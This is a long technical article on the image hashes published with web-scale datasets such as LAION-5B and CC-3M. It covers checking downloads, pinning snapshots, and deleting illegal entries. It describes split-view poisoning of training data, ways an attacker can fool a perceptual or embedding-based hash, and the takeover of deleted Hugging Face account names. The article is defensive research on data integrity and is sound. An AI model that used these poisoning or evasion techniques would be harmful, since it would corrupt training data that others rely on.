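Published accounts disagree about which hash functions LAION's datasets use. Carlini and colleagues report that the three parts of LAION-5B, as well as LAION-400M, now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images. In its announcement of the revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, LAION mentions MD5 and SHA-1. The *img2dataset* documentation gives LAION-5B as its example of a dataset with image hashes, and its sample command checks them with MD5.

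The evidence is strongest for MD5. Two sources name it, and LAION must have had MD5 hashes of its own, because it found more than 1,100 images by comparing its hashes with MD5 lists from outside organisations. The other accounts may also be true, since LAION could have computed several kinds of hash and put them in different releases. LAION's Hugging Face page for the English part of Re-LAION-5B has no dataset card, which would normally explain the columns.

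A user can tell which hash function a particular file uses by counting the characters in one of its hashes. In hexadecimal, the usual text format, an MD5 hash has 32 characters, a SHA-1 hash has 40 and a SHA-256 hash has 64. The function matters because *img2dataset* can compute MD5, SHA-256 and SHA-512 but not SHA-1, so anyone with a SHA-1 column would need other software to check it.

### What the hashes cost to store

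Re-LAION-5B has 5,526,641,167 entries. At 32 bytes each, their SHA-256 hashes take about 177 gigabytes. The usual text form, hexadecimal, doubles this because it uses two characters per byte.

| Function | Bytes per hash | Stored as binary | Stored as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 16 | 88 GB | 177 GB |
| SHA-1 | 20 | 111 GB | 221 GB |
| SHA-256 | 32 | 177 GB | 354 GB |

Hash values look random, so compression cannot make them smaller than their binary size. Beaumont gives about 800 gigabytes for the URLs and captions of LAION-5B, so adding binary SHA-256 hashes makes the list about 22% larger. The images take 240 terabytes even after *img2dataset* has shrunk them, more than a thousand times as much as the hashes.

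The proportions are similar for CommonPool. DataComp's download instructions list 3 terabytes of metadata and 450 terabytes of images for the full version. SHA-256 hashes for 12.8 billion images take about 410 gigabytes, or less than 0.1% of the size of the images.

Choosing MD5 over SHA-256 would save 88 gigabytes on Re-LAION-5B, which is very little for anyone who can store the images. Keeping only the first half of each SHA-256 hash would save the same amount but reduce the work of finding a collision from 2^128 attempts to 2^64. The known attacks on SHA-1 take a similar number of steps, and researchers have already carried them out.

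A publisher who forgets to compute the hashes has to download the whole dataset again. A single download of LAION-5B took ten machines a week.

### Who publishes image hashes

Carlini and colleagues recorded which datasets came with hashes when they began their study, then wrote to the publishers. By their count, six of the datasets added SHA-256 hashes. The table combines their record with later accounts from LAION and DataComp.

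| Dataset | Released | Image hashes |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | Added in version 1.2 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | Yes |
| VGG Face | 2015 | None |
| CC-3M | 2018 | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | Added after the study |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | Added after the study |
| LAION-5B (three parts) | 2022 | Added in 2023 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | Perceptual hashes only |
| CommonPool | 2023 | SHA-256 from the start |
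| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | 2023 | None at release |

COYO-700M's perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to a picture, but an attacker can deceive them on purpose.

A dataset's age is a poor guide to whether it has hashes. Two face datasets from the early 2010s had them, while most of the much larger later lists did not. Direct contact seems to have worked better than publication alone. Six datasets, all from Google or LAION, gained hashes after the researchers wrote to the publishers, but three new datasets appeared without any after the paper was public. CommonPool is the exception among the 2023 releases. Gadre and colleagues cite the poisoning study as their reason for including hashes, and their team included Beaumont and other LAION members, who already knew of the problem.

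The survey by Carlini and colleagues ends in 2023, so users have to check newer datasets one at a time. A hash column helps, but users also need to know that it covers the raw image files and when the publisher downloaded them.

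## Checking downloads and deciding what to do with mismatches

A hash list protects only users whose software checks downloaded files against it. The main drawback is lost data, because websites often alter their images for ordinary reasons, and a strict check removes those images along with any malicious ones.

### Computing a hash and verifying it

The downloader *img2dataset* records the SHA-256 hash of every raw file by default, through its `compute_hash` option. A separate option, `verify_hash`, compares each hash with the publisher's and drops the images that do not match, but it is off by default. With the default settings, the tool therefore records correct hashes for images an attacker has replaced, but keeps those images without detecting the replacement.

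With both options on, each image goes through these steps:

1. The tool requests the URL and waits up to ten seconds for the file.
2. It hashes the raw bytes it received.
3. It compares the result with the hash in the same row of the publisher's list.
4. If the two differ, it drops the image.
5. If they match, it resizes the image, converts it to the chosen format and saves it.

The user has to name the column that holds the publisher's hashes and the function that produced them. In CommonPool's metadata, as Gadre and colleagues list it, the column is called "sha256". The options for that list are:

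```
--compute_hash "sha256" --verify_hash '["sha256","sha256"]'
```

The first value in the brackets is the column and the second is the hash function. The list must be in a format with columns, such as CSV or Parquet, rather than the tool's default format, a plain text file of URLs.

A user who forgets the second option may not have to download everything again. The tool has already recorded a SHA-256 hash for each image, so the user can compare these hashes with the publisher's list and delete the images that differ. This works for CommonPool, but not for a list that has only MD5 hashes. To repeat the download with verification on, the user has to choose the "overwrite" mode or a new folder. Otherwise the tool resumes the earlier download by default and skips the parts it has already finished, leaving those images unchecked.

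The bytes that pass the check must be the same ones that reach the training set. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) describes a system for publishing company data that guards against an attacker overwriting a file in the gap between the check and publication. The system hashes the bytes again at publication and rejects them if the hash has changed. An image downloader can avoid a similar gap by hashing each file in memory and passing that same copy to the resizing step. A separate script that downloads each picture again to check it would leave the gap open.

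### Downloaders that ignored the hashes

PubFig and FaceScrub, the two older face datasets with hashes, had no official downloader, so users relied on third-party scripts. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while the PubFig one required the user to run a second script afterwards.

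The researchers then added the verification option to *img2dataset*. It prevents the attack only for people who turn it on, although the researchers say it does so for anyone who uses the tool.

Some newer tools make checking easier. *cautious-robot*, a downloader for smaller image collections, records a checksum for every file it saves and compares it with the publisher's if the user names the column containing the publisher's checksums. A checksum is a short value used to detect changes in a file, and in these tools it is a cryptographic hash. The downloader keeps the original files and puts resized copies in a separate folder, so the user can repeat the check later. Its default hash function is MD5, so a user with a SHA-256 list has to change that setting.

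### What verification cost Conceptual Captions 3M

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues downloaded the URLs in CC-3M again and compared the files with copies from 2018. This let them measure how much of a five-year-old dataset would pass a strict hash check.

| | Images | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2018 download | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online, with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |
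| Still online, with a different hash | 1.8 million | 55% |

Verification reduces 2.9 million usable images to 1.1 million, a loss of 62%. The researchers describe a threefold reduction in the size of the dataset, but that includes 400,000 images that had gone offline, which a user would have lost with or without a hash check.

If the matching images had disappeared at a steady rate, about 20% of them would have gone each year. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two dates, and a large website can change all its pictures in one day. Still, it suggests that a user who downloads a list soon after its release will lose far fewer images than one who waits five years.

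Files in research repositories match their checksums far more often than files in CC-3M do. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) describes a collection of 37 data releases from hosts such as Zenodo, which store files for researchers. The hosts had published checksums for 5,935 of the files, and all of them matched. The losses in CC-3M therefore come from the live web, where website owners have no reason to keep a file unchanged, rather than from a weakness in hash checking.

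### Why most mismatches are harmless

An image's cryptographic hash changes if a website recompresses, crops or resizes the image, or replaces it with a sharper version. Even removing metadata, such as the date a photograph was taken, changes the hash. According to the *img2dataset* documentation, some of the images the tool's check drops "are actually still good".

Written pages change in the same way, and digital library researchers call this content drift. In a 2016 study of web links in scholarly papers, more than 75% of the links led to content that had changed since the paper cited it (cited in Macgregor and Davidson, 2025, *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion in the scholarly record*).

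Carlini and colleagues did not sort the 1.8 million changed images by cause, but their figures for expired domains limit how many could have been malicious. In August 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought domains holding about 0.08% of CC-3M, or roughly 2,600 images. Replacing all of those images would have accounted for about one in 700 of the mismatches. All the expired domains together held 1.04% of the dataset, a number of images equal to about 2% of the mismatches. These figures exclude domains that new owners had already bought, but the researchers searched CC-3M's larger domains and found no sign of an attack.

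A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Users still cannot ignore mismatches, because a thousand malicious images would be enough for some attacks and very hard to find among 1.8 million harmless changes.

### What discarding does to the selection

The images that survive a hash check come from websites that leave their files alone, such as abandoned blogs and static archives, so they are not a random sample of the dataset. A shop that recompresses its whole catalogue every year would disappear from the dataset, along with the kinds of product that only such shops photograph. Nobody appears to have measured how this changes a model trained on the surviving images.

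The effect could be large because a few hosts supply many of the pictures. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of how websites object to the use of their images for training, looked at 128 million items from CommonPool. Of these, 47.7 million had English captions and could still be downloaded. Fifty domains hosted 21.5 million, or 45%, of those downloadable items. If one of the largest hosts changed its compression settings, a strict check would remove all its pictures.

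This kind of selection begins before anyone compares hashes. *CHICO* (2026), a dataset of cultural-heritage records, provides image URLs with checksums and leaves users to download and check the files. Its publishers kept only records whose links led to a usable image, which favoured institutions that link directly to their pictures over those that link to a viewing page or a packaged set of scans.

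People who train models already discard much of their data. DataComp-1B, for example, keeps 1.4 billion of CommonPool's 12.8 billion items. But that selection was meant to improve the resulting models, whereas a hash check selects for websites that don't change their files. A user with a large list can replace the lost images with others from the same list, as the downloader in *Theia* did when links were dead. The replacements need the same hash check, and they will restore the number of images but not the missing websites.

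### The reviewers' objection

The burden of verification is relevant to the conference reviewers' complaint that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. In their reply, Carlini and colleagues compare the attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers have had a reliable defence for many years, but SQL injection still matters because some of them do not use it.

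The researchers also reply that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked the checks. This is true only if PubFig and FaceScrub, which included hashes, are too small to count. Even these two datasets support the researchers' wider point, since most download scripts ignored the hashes.

The reviewers were right that the attack reveals no weakness in hash functions. Their objection is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the attack, because they assume publishers could add the missing protection without any drawback. The researchers report that LAION made its hashes optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. The CC-3M figures show why a user might make that choice, and why the researchers call for new defences that would preserve more of the data.

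### Options for a file that does not match

A user can discard a mismatched file, set it aside for review, look for an archived copy of the original, or accept it if it looks similar enough.

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies advise downloaders to discard any file that fails the hash check. Discarding the file is the only option that needs no judgement about the new version, and it keeps out every change made after the publisher hashed the original. It is the right default for anyone who can do without the lost data.

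A user can keep mismatched files out of training until someone has reviewed them. With *img2dataset*, this means leaving `verify_hash` off and using `save_additional_columns` to copy the publisher's hash into the metadata next to the computed one. The publisher's column may need a new name first to avoid a clash. A short script can then separate the rows where the hashes differ.

Reviewing the 1.8 million changed images in CC-3M one by one would take 2,500 hours at five seconds each. It is quicker to group them by domain and look up when the current owner registered each domain. If a domain changed hands after the publisher collected the images, the user should discard everything on it. If the owner is the same and thousands of images changed together, the site has probably recompressed them, although the registration date would not reveal that someone had broken into the site.

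Repeated hashes are another useful sign. For instance, the 1,000 identical copies in the CLIP experiment would all have the same new hash. This test would also flag many innocent repeats, such as "image not available" notices, which a user would also want to remove. An attacker could avoid the test by changing one pixel in each copy.

Publishers can do this work once for all their users. The agencies recommend that publishers periodically download the items on their own lists again, check whatever has changed, and either remove it or flag it for review. A publisher could then issue a new hash for each changed image that passes. This would recover much of the lost data, but users would have to trust the publisher's review.

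**The user can look for an archived copy.** The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps old copies of web content, and the Memento protocol lets software request a page as it stood on a given date. If the archived file's hash matches the one in the publisher's list, the file is the original, and the user does not have to trust the archive. The same is true of a copy from another researcher or a stranger.

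However, an archive may never have saved the picture. Macgregor and Davidson cite a 2007 study in which the Wayback Machine could supply only about 53% of the online sources that researchers had cited. The service has improved since then, but the study concerned scholarly citations, so it is weak evidence about shop photographs and blog pictures. Requesting hundreds of millions of files would also be impractical. This option suits a small or valuable dataset better than one the size of LAION-5B.

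The user can accept a near match, keeping a changed image if a more tolerant comparison shows that it still resembles the original. This would keep most of the images with harmless changes, but an attacker could design a malicious image to pass the comparison.

### Why near matches can be deceived

A perceptual hash is a short value that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. A typical method shrinks the picture to a small greyscale version, measures 64 broad patterns of light and dark, and uses one bit to record whether each is stronger or weaker than the median. To check a downloaded picture, the user counts the bits that differ between its hash and the original's, and accepts the picture if the count is below a chosen limit.

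With a limit of 10 bits, about one unrelated picture in 100 million would pass by chance if the pictures' bits were random. An ordinary computer can make and test that many variations of a malicious picture.

An attacker can also search for a match deliberately. With SHA-256, a failed attempt gives no clue about what to try next. A perceptual hash tolerates harmless changes because it changes only slightly when the picture does, but this also lets the attacker make a small adjustment, check whether the hash has moved closer to the original's, and repeat until it is close enough. In 2022 Lukas Struppek and colleagues used slight changes of this kind to force matches in NeuralHash, a perceptual hash that Apple had designed to detect illegal images.

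Comparing embeddings, the numerical summaries that CLIP makes of pictures, has the same weakness. The usual measure of how alike two embeddings *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. CLIP is public, so an attacker can calculate which pixel changes would bring a malicious picture's embedding closer to the original's.

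A strict similarity limit also rejects many harmless images. For example, Carlini and colleagues counted 183 million LAION-400M images as changed because their similarity was below 0.99. A looser limit would keep more images but let an attacker alter them more without being detected.

It is still unclear how much a near-match check would hinder a real poisoning attack. An attacker may find it hard to teach the model something false with a picture that resembles the original closely enough to pass. Carlini and colleagues leave this question to future research, but they expect that attackers could fool perceptual hashes and conclude that switching to them would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

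Tolerant matching methods such as perceptual hashing work well when nobody is altering images to produce a false match. *Dataset Collections* (2026) recommends tolerant matching for finding repeated scans in collections of medical images, where exact hashes miss copies whose compression or metadata has changed slightly. A hospital has no reason to disguise one scan as another. For URL lists, perceptual hashes can help a reviewer decide which mismatches to examine first, but they should not be used to decide what enters the training set.

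### Structured data has an exact solution

For some kinds of data, software can ignore harmless changes without helping an attacker. In *Same Data, Different Bytes*, Gao and Clark (2026) developed a method for JSON, a common text format for structured records. Two JSON files can contain the same information in different bytes. For instance, one program may write a number as 34 and another as 34.0, so ordinary hashes of the two files differ.

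Their method first converts each file to a standard form, with fields in a fixed order, equal numbers written the same way, and equivalent accented characters given the same encoding. It then computes a SHA-256 hash of the result. The files with 34 and 34.0 have the same hash, while a file with 43 has a different one. If the conversion would lose any of a number's digits, the software reports that it cannot check the file.

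Gao and Clark tested this with six AI models acting as agents, which had to decide whether to accept a dataset that another agent had passed on. The agents accepted equivalent data and used it correctly in 28.5% of trials with an ordinary checksum and 98.8% with the new method. They correctly rejected altered data in 93.8% of trials with the checksum and 97.4% with the new method. These figures measure the agents' decisions, so the failures include some cases where an agent rejected data even though the hashes matched.

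The method works because JSON users can state exactly which differences do not matter. *Proof-Gated Publication* applies the same principle to tables with a standard form that ignores row order. A publisher could use either approach for captions and labels.

Images have no such rule. The closest equivalent would be to decode each image and hash its pixels. That hash would stay the same if the metadata changed or the image was converted between lossless formats. But resizing, cropping, or re-saving a JPEG at a different quality changes the pixels. No exact rule separates those changes from a malicious edit, so hashing pixels would not recover most of the images that CC-3M lost.

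### Testing the pipeline with known bad files

A download with verification off looks much like one with verification on, so users should test their settings before a large run. In an eight-image example in the documentation for *cautious-robot*, the developers deliberately changed one checksum. The tool downloaded all eight files, reported one mismatch, and wrote the details of that mismatch to a separate file. The example does not show the tool deleting the image, so users should remove any mismatched images before training.

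A slightly larger test can catch other mistakes. It needs a short list of images with correct hashes and one web address that the user controls.

| Test item | How to prepare it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Good image | Leave it unchanged | Kept |
| Wrong hash | Change one character of the hash in the list | Rejected |
| Replaced picture | Record the hash, then put a different valid picture at the same address | Rejected |
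| Swapped hashes | Exchange the hashes of two different images | Both rejected |
| Missing hash | Leave the hash blank | Rejected or reported |

Without the good image, a pipeline that rejects everything, for example because the user chose the wrong hash function, would appear to pass. The swapped hashes show whether the software compares each image with the hash in its own row or accepts any hash on the list. The blank hash tests whether the software accepts an image when there is no hash to compare it with.

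*img2dataset* saves each image's result in the `status` and `error_message` fields, and the totals in a file ending in `_stats`. The user should check that the bad images failed because of their hashes. The tool drops images for other reasons, such as a slow server or a website's request not to use its images for AI, and either could make a broken test look successful.

After five years, most of the CC-3M images still online no longer matched, so if a full run over an old list finds no mismatches, the downloader probably didn't compare the hashes.

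### Why spot checks cannot replace full verification

Checking a random sample would be less work than checking every file, but malicious images can be too rare for a sample to find. If a share *p* of the dataset is malicious, the chance that a random sample of *n* items includes at least one malicious item is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a 95% chance, the sample size has to be

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

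| Malicious items | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1% of the dataset | 299 |
| 0.01% of the dataset | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 in 408 million | about 1.2 million |
| 250 in 408 million | about 4.9 million |

The third row matches the CLIP experiment on LAION-400M. At its usual speed, *img2dataset* downloads 1.2 million images in about 15 minutes, so the auditor's main problem is recognising a malicious image in the sample. If the images had changed as much as those in CC-3M, more than 700,000 of the sample would fail the hash check, and on average only three of them would be malicious. Finding one of those would show that an attack had taken place, but about 997 malicious images outside the sample would remain in the dataset.

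Full verification avoids this because nobody has to recognise anything. The software rejects all 1,000 replaced images along with the harmless changes.

A user can still estimate from a small sample what share of items will fail verification. If the user downloads 1,000 randomly chosen items that are still online and checks their hashes, the share that fails will usually be within about three percentage points of the figure for the whole list. The items should come from all parts of the list, because neighbouring rows may come from the same website and change together.

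## Keeping a fixed copy: how to pin a snapshot and how to delete from it

Checking downloaded images against the hashes in a URL list lets a user reject a changed image, but it does not recover the original. A stored copy of the files preserves the originals and prevents split-view poisoning, which depends on users downloading from the live web later. Someone who buys a domain after the snapshot is taken cannot change the files its users receive.

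A stored copy also avoids losing images to harmless mismatches. By 2023, only a third of the images in the 2018 download of CC-3M were still online and unchanged. Anyone who had kept the 2018 files still had every image, including any that were already malicious in 2018.

Most organisations that could train on a dataset this large can afford to store a copy. The scaled-down images of LAION-5B take up 240 terabytes, which would fit on twelve 20-terabyte hard disks, not counting spares. If the publisher offers only a list of image URLs, users can download the images once, check them against the publisher's hashes, and keep the checked copy for all later training runs.

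### From a folder of files to a version name

A stored copy can still change. A disk can develop faults, or a colleague can overwrite a file by mistake. Pinning a training run to one exact version takes five steps:

1. Store the files where training jobs can read them but not change them.
2. Write a manifest, which is a file that lists every item in the version with its hash.
3. Hash the manifest.
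4. Use that hash as the name of the version.
5. Record the name with the training run, and check the files against it before the run starts.

On a Linux computer, three commands do most of the work:

```
find data -type f -print0 | LC_ALL=C sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum > manifest.txt
sha256sum manifest.txt
sha256sum --check --quiet manifest.txt
```

The first command writes the manifest, with one line per file. `LC_ALL=C` keeps the lines in the same order on computers with different language settings, since a different order would change the manifest's hash. The second command prints that hash, which is the version's name. Before training, the user runs the second command again to confirm that the manifest is the recorded one, then runs the third, which rehashes every file and reports any that differ from the manifest.

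The third command ignores files that are in the folder but not in the manifest, so an attacker could add images without causing an error. The training software should read only the files listed in the manifest.

The hashes in a URL list have to be computed from the raw files, but a snapshot's manifest should list hashes of the files as stored, because every user receives the same processed files. The raw-file hashes are still worth keeping in the metadata, since they connect the stored images to what the websites originally sent.

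Hashing a packed archive can cause false alarms. *Public Battery Field Data* mentions three records on a university server that rebuilds the download archive on every request. Archives often contain their creation time, so two archives of identical files can have different hashes. The publisher should either hash the files inside or build the archive once and keep it.

That project hashed all 7,209 of its files, including those whose hosts had published no checksum. For files without a published checksum, users can confirm that their copy matches the project's, but not that the host sent the project the right file.

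Hashing a 240-terabyte snapshot would take about eight hours on 16 processor cores, if each core hashes 500 megabytes a second and the disks can supply the data that fast.

### Checking one file with a Merkle tree

A user who has the whole dataset can check it with only the manifest's hash. Checking a single image against the version's name would require the entire manifest, and for Re-LAION-5B the SHA-256 hashes alone take 177 gigabytes. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, greatly reduces the data needed for this check.

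The publisher hashes each file, then combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. This last value is the root. A real tree uses SHA-256 throughout, but a toy rule makes the arithmetic easy to follow. To combine a left value *a* with a right value *b*, take the last three digits of 7*a* + 13*b*. Suppose that four files have the hashes 412, 187, 655 and 230:

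```
                  root 680
                /          \
            315              575
           /   \            /   \
        412     187      655     230
       file A  file B   file C  file D
```

The publisher calculates the upper values as follows:

- 7 × 412 + 13 × 187 = 5,315, which gives 315.
- 7 × 655 + 13 × 230 = 7,575, which gives 575.
- 7 × 315 + 13 × 575 = 9,680, which gives the root, 680.

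A user who knows the root and has only file C also needs the hash of file D (230) and the combined value for files A and B (315) from the publisher. The user hashes file C to get 655, combines it with 230 to get 575, and combines 315 with 575 to get 680. This matches the root, so file C belongs to the version. If an attacker had replaced file C with a file whose hash was 312, the user would have gotten 467 instead.

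Anyone could find other numbers that lead to 680 under the toy rule, but nobody can do the equivalent with SHA-256, so a 32-byte root commits the publisher to every file in the set and its position. To check a file, the user needs only one more hash each time the dataset doubles in size, so 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte, are enough for the 5.5 billion entries of Re-LAION-5B.

In a captioned dataset, the lowest hashes should cover the whole record, including the address and caption. Publishers should use an existing library instead of writing their own. Good libraries hash files and pairs of hashes slightly differently so that no one can pass off a pair of hashes as a file.

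A hash tree adds little for a user who downloads the whole dataset. It is more useful to an auditor who samples a few thousand images, or to someone who trains on a small subset of it.

### Names that can move

A recorded version name is useful only if it always leads to the same data. Many common names do not.

| Name | Who can change what it leads to |
|---|---|
| Web address | Whoever controls the domain |
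| Account and dataset name | The account's owner, or a stranger who registers the name after the owner deletes it |
| Branch such as "main", or "latest" | Anyone with permission to update the dataset |
| Tag such as "v1.2" | Anyone with permission to move the tag |
| Commit hash | Nobody, unless they can find a second preimage |
| Content address, such as a manifest hash or Merkle root | Nobody, unless they can find a second preimage |

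Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, keeps each dataset in a Git repository. Git records successive versions of a folder and names each version, or commit, by a hash that covers the files and the history before them. The same files in two repositories therefore usually have different commit hashes, whereas a manifest hash depends only on the files and their names.

According to Hugging Face's *Load* documentation page, the `revision` setting accepts a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Its example uses `revision="main"`, which does not pin a version, because publishers normally update that branch. A user who wants a fixed version has to supply the full commit hash.

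The Hugging Face forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* describes a convenient way to get a copy from a single commit. The `snapshot_download` function looks up the commit that "main" currently points to, then downloads every file from that commit. A script that requests files one at a time from "main" could mix files from two versions if the publisher updates the dataset partway through.

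Even a full commit hash can fail to pin the data. In January 2026, a user reported on Hugging Face's issue tracker that when `load_dataset` cannot find a dataset online, it ignores the `revision` setting and uses a copy saved on the user's computer. A contributor who proposed a fix in April explained that the function then returns whichever saved version changed most recently. Both the report and the proposed fix were still open in late April.

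Many training clusters have no internet connection. On such a cluster, someone who tried out a newer version of the dataset the week before could train on it while the log records the older commit. Comparing the loaded files with a manifest would reveal the error.

Account names carry a risk similar to that of expired domains. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload files under the old addresses. Until someone did, users requesting the old files would get an error, unless the owner had moved the files to a new account before deleting the old one. In that case, Hugging Face redirected requests to the new account, and users noticed nothing until someone else registered the old name and the redirection stopped.

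The researchers registered abandoned names and uploaded models under them. Code in those models gave the researchers access to the machines that ran it, first on Google's Vertex AI and then on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could register. Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared.

Saraf and Balassiano tested only models, but model and dataset repositories sit under the same account names, so the takeover would presumably work for datasets too. They first recommend pinning a commit hash. The new owner's repository does not contain the old commit, so a pinned download fails instead of fetching the attacker's files. They also recommend keeping a private copy, which protects against the failed download too.

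Readable version numbers are helpful alongside hashes. *Hypergraphx-data* (Lotito, Betti and colleagues, 2026) describes a repository of 103 network datasets that gives every version a three-part number and a SHA-256 hash. The first part of the number rises when a new version adds or removes nodes or links, the second when it adds descriptive information, and the third when it corrects small errors. People can see from the number how much has changed, and software can use the hash to confirm which version it has. The repository also keeps a permanent record of the hashes at each release, with a log of the changes.

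### Pinned addresses and pinned content

Hugging Face also hosts URL lists, including Re-LAION-5B. Pinning one of these lists to a commit hash fixes the addresses and captions, but the images remain on other people's websites and can still change.

| What the user pins | Detects a changed image | Can supply the original |
|---|---|---|
| URL list without image hashes | No | No |
| URL list with image hashes, checked at download | Yes | Only if the website still has it |
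| Stored files with a manifest | Yes | Yes |

A training log that gives only the commit of a URL list does not identify the training data. The log should also include the manifest hash of the downloaded files.

Common Crawl stores the pages themselves in a format called WARC (Web ARChive), so its archives can serve as pinned content. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) shows a record of a radio station's page from December 2013. The record holds the address, the time of the visit, the server's full response and two SHA-1 hashes, which the format calls digests. The payload digest covers the page, and the block digest covers the page and the headers the server sent with it.

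These digests have 32 characters, so a user could mistake them for MD5 hashes written in hexadecimal. Common Crawl writes them in base32, which uses more letters than hexadecimal, so any letter after F shows that a digest is not one of those hashes.

*Accessing WARC files via SQL* (Nagel, 2019) shows that Common Crawl's searchable index repeats the payload digest in a column called `content_digest`. Someone building a text dataset can record the crawl, address, time and digest of every page so that others can later fetch the same records from the archive.

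The user should compare a digest with the archived record, because a new download from the website may differ even if nobody has edited the page. In Merity's example, the server sent 18,953 compressed bytes but the stored record is 73,873 bytes, so the crawler evidently unpacked the page before storing it. Common Crawl also cuts off long files. The limit was 1 mebibyte (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and has been 5 mebibytes since, according to its *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024).

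Common Crawl also publishes each page's plain text in separate WET files, whose records have their own digests. A dataset built from WET files should record those digests, since the page's digest covers different bytes.

### LAION-5B and the images that had to go

A publisher sometimes has to remove an item, and a fixed copy makes this harder. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected cases, about a third of which outside experts had confirmed. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day Thiel reported the links and asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected links.

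LAION wanted to find these images without opening any of the links. It reused the image hashes that it had computed against poisoning in early 2023, and compared them with lists of hashes of known illegal images:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
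| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION counts 2,236 links, presumably because some appeared on more than one list. The 2,236 include 1,008 links that the Stanford report had found working.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected abuse images known to these organisations, since many of the links are probably dead. The dataset could have contained more illegal images than that, because exact hashes miss altered copies of known pictures and the hash lists cover only pictures the organisations have seen.

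LAION therefore also removed entries with both a very high score for explicit content and suspicious words in the caption. In total it removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the pictures might reveal private information about children.

On 30 August 2024, LAION released the result as Re-LAION-5B. A second, stricter version also leaves out most other explicit images, bringing the total removed to about 176 million.

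People who had already downloaded LAION-5B could keep their copy and delete everything missing from the new list. Comparing the old and new lists does not reveal which links are illegal, because those links make up only about one in 29,000 of the 65 million removed entries. A public list of the 2,236 illegal links would have been a directory of abuse material. Publishing only their hashes would also have been unsafe, because anyone with an old list that included image hashes could have looked up the addresses.

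Other hosts also had copies of the old list. Hugging Face has disabled one, a third-party upload, and directs visitors to Re-LAION-5B. Anyone who pinned a training run to a commit in that repository can still name the exact version they used, but can no longer download it from there.

### A new root and a published difference

If a publisher edits a dataset and keeps the old version name, honest users will see hash mismatches and have no way to distinguish the deletion from tampering. Issuing a new version avoids this. In the four-file example, suppose that the publisher has to delete file C:

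1. The publisher deletes the file but keeps its hash, 655.
2. The publisher builds a new tree from files A, B and D. File D no longer has a partner, so its hash moves up unchanged, and the new root is the last three digits of 7 × 315 + 13 × 230 = 5,195, which is 195.
3. The publisher announces that version 195 replaces version 680 and that the difference is the removal of the entry with hash 655.

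A user with the old manifest can delete that entry, recalculate the root and get 195, which confirms that the publisher changed nothing else. An auditor can still check file D against the old root, because the calculation needs only the hash of file C. So the record of an earlier training run can still be verified after the illegal or private file is deleted.

The published difference can include harmless entries to hide the illegal ones, as LAION's did. Manifests from before and after the removal would also let outsiders check LAION's totals. Removing 65 million entries from 5.85 billion should leave about 5.79 billion, and even the stricter version should have about 5.67 billion, but LAION gives the total for Re-LAION-5B as 5.53 billion. LAION's announcement does not explain the gap, but the manifests would show which entries account for it.

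Keeping the hash of a deleted file poses a small privacy risk, because anyone who already has the file can confirm that it was once in the dataset. The risk is greater for short pieces of text such as phone numbers, because an attacker can hash every possible number until one matches. To prevent this, the publisher can add a long random value to each item before hashing it, give users that value along with the item, and delete both together.

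Deletion is also harder when the publisher packs many images into each archive. At 10,000 images per archive, LAION-5B would fill about 585,000 archives. Removing 2,236 images would change at most 0.4% of them, but removing 65 million would change almost all of them, since an average archive would lose about 112 images. If the manifest also lists a hash for each image, users can delete the unwanted images from their own archives and check the remaining ones without downloading everything again.

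### Why Common Crawl does not delete

Common Crawl says in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that it cannot edit stored WARC files "without breaking their integrity". When it receives a removal request, it instead leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. The pages stay in the old archives, where anyone who has the file locations can still read them.

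The foundation was responding to an investigation in *The Atlantic*, which found no sign that anyone had modified the stored content since 2016, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. In June 2026, a trade body for US publishers increased the pressure by demanding that Common Crawl remove its members' work from existing datasets, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*.

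The WARC format makes deletion difficult but not impossible. Each record has its own digests, so removing one leaves the others valid. But later records in the file would move to new positions, and Common Crawl would have to rewrite the index that people use to find them. It could release the result as a new version, much as LAION did, but this would be a lot of work because the archive holds many petabytes.

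Common Crawl (2025) published a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received, to alert people who use its data. Someone with a pinned copy can remove the listed sites, build a new manifest and record the result as a new version.

### Legal limits on public copies

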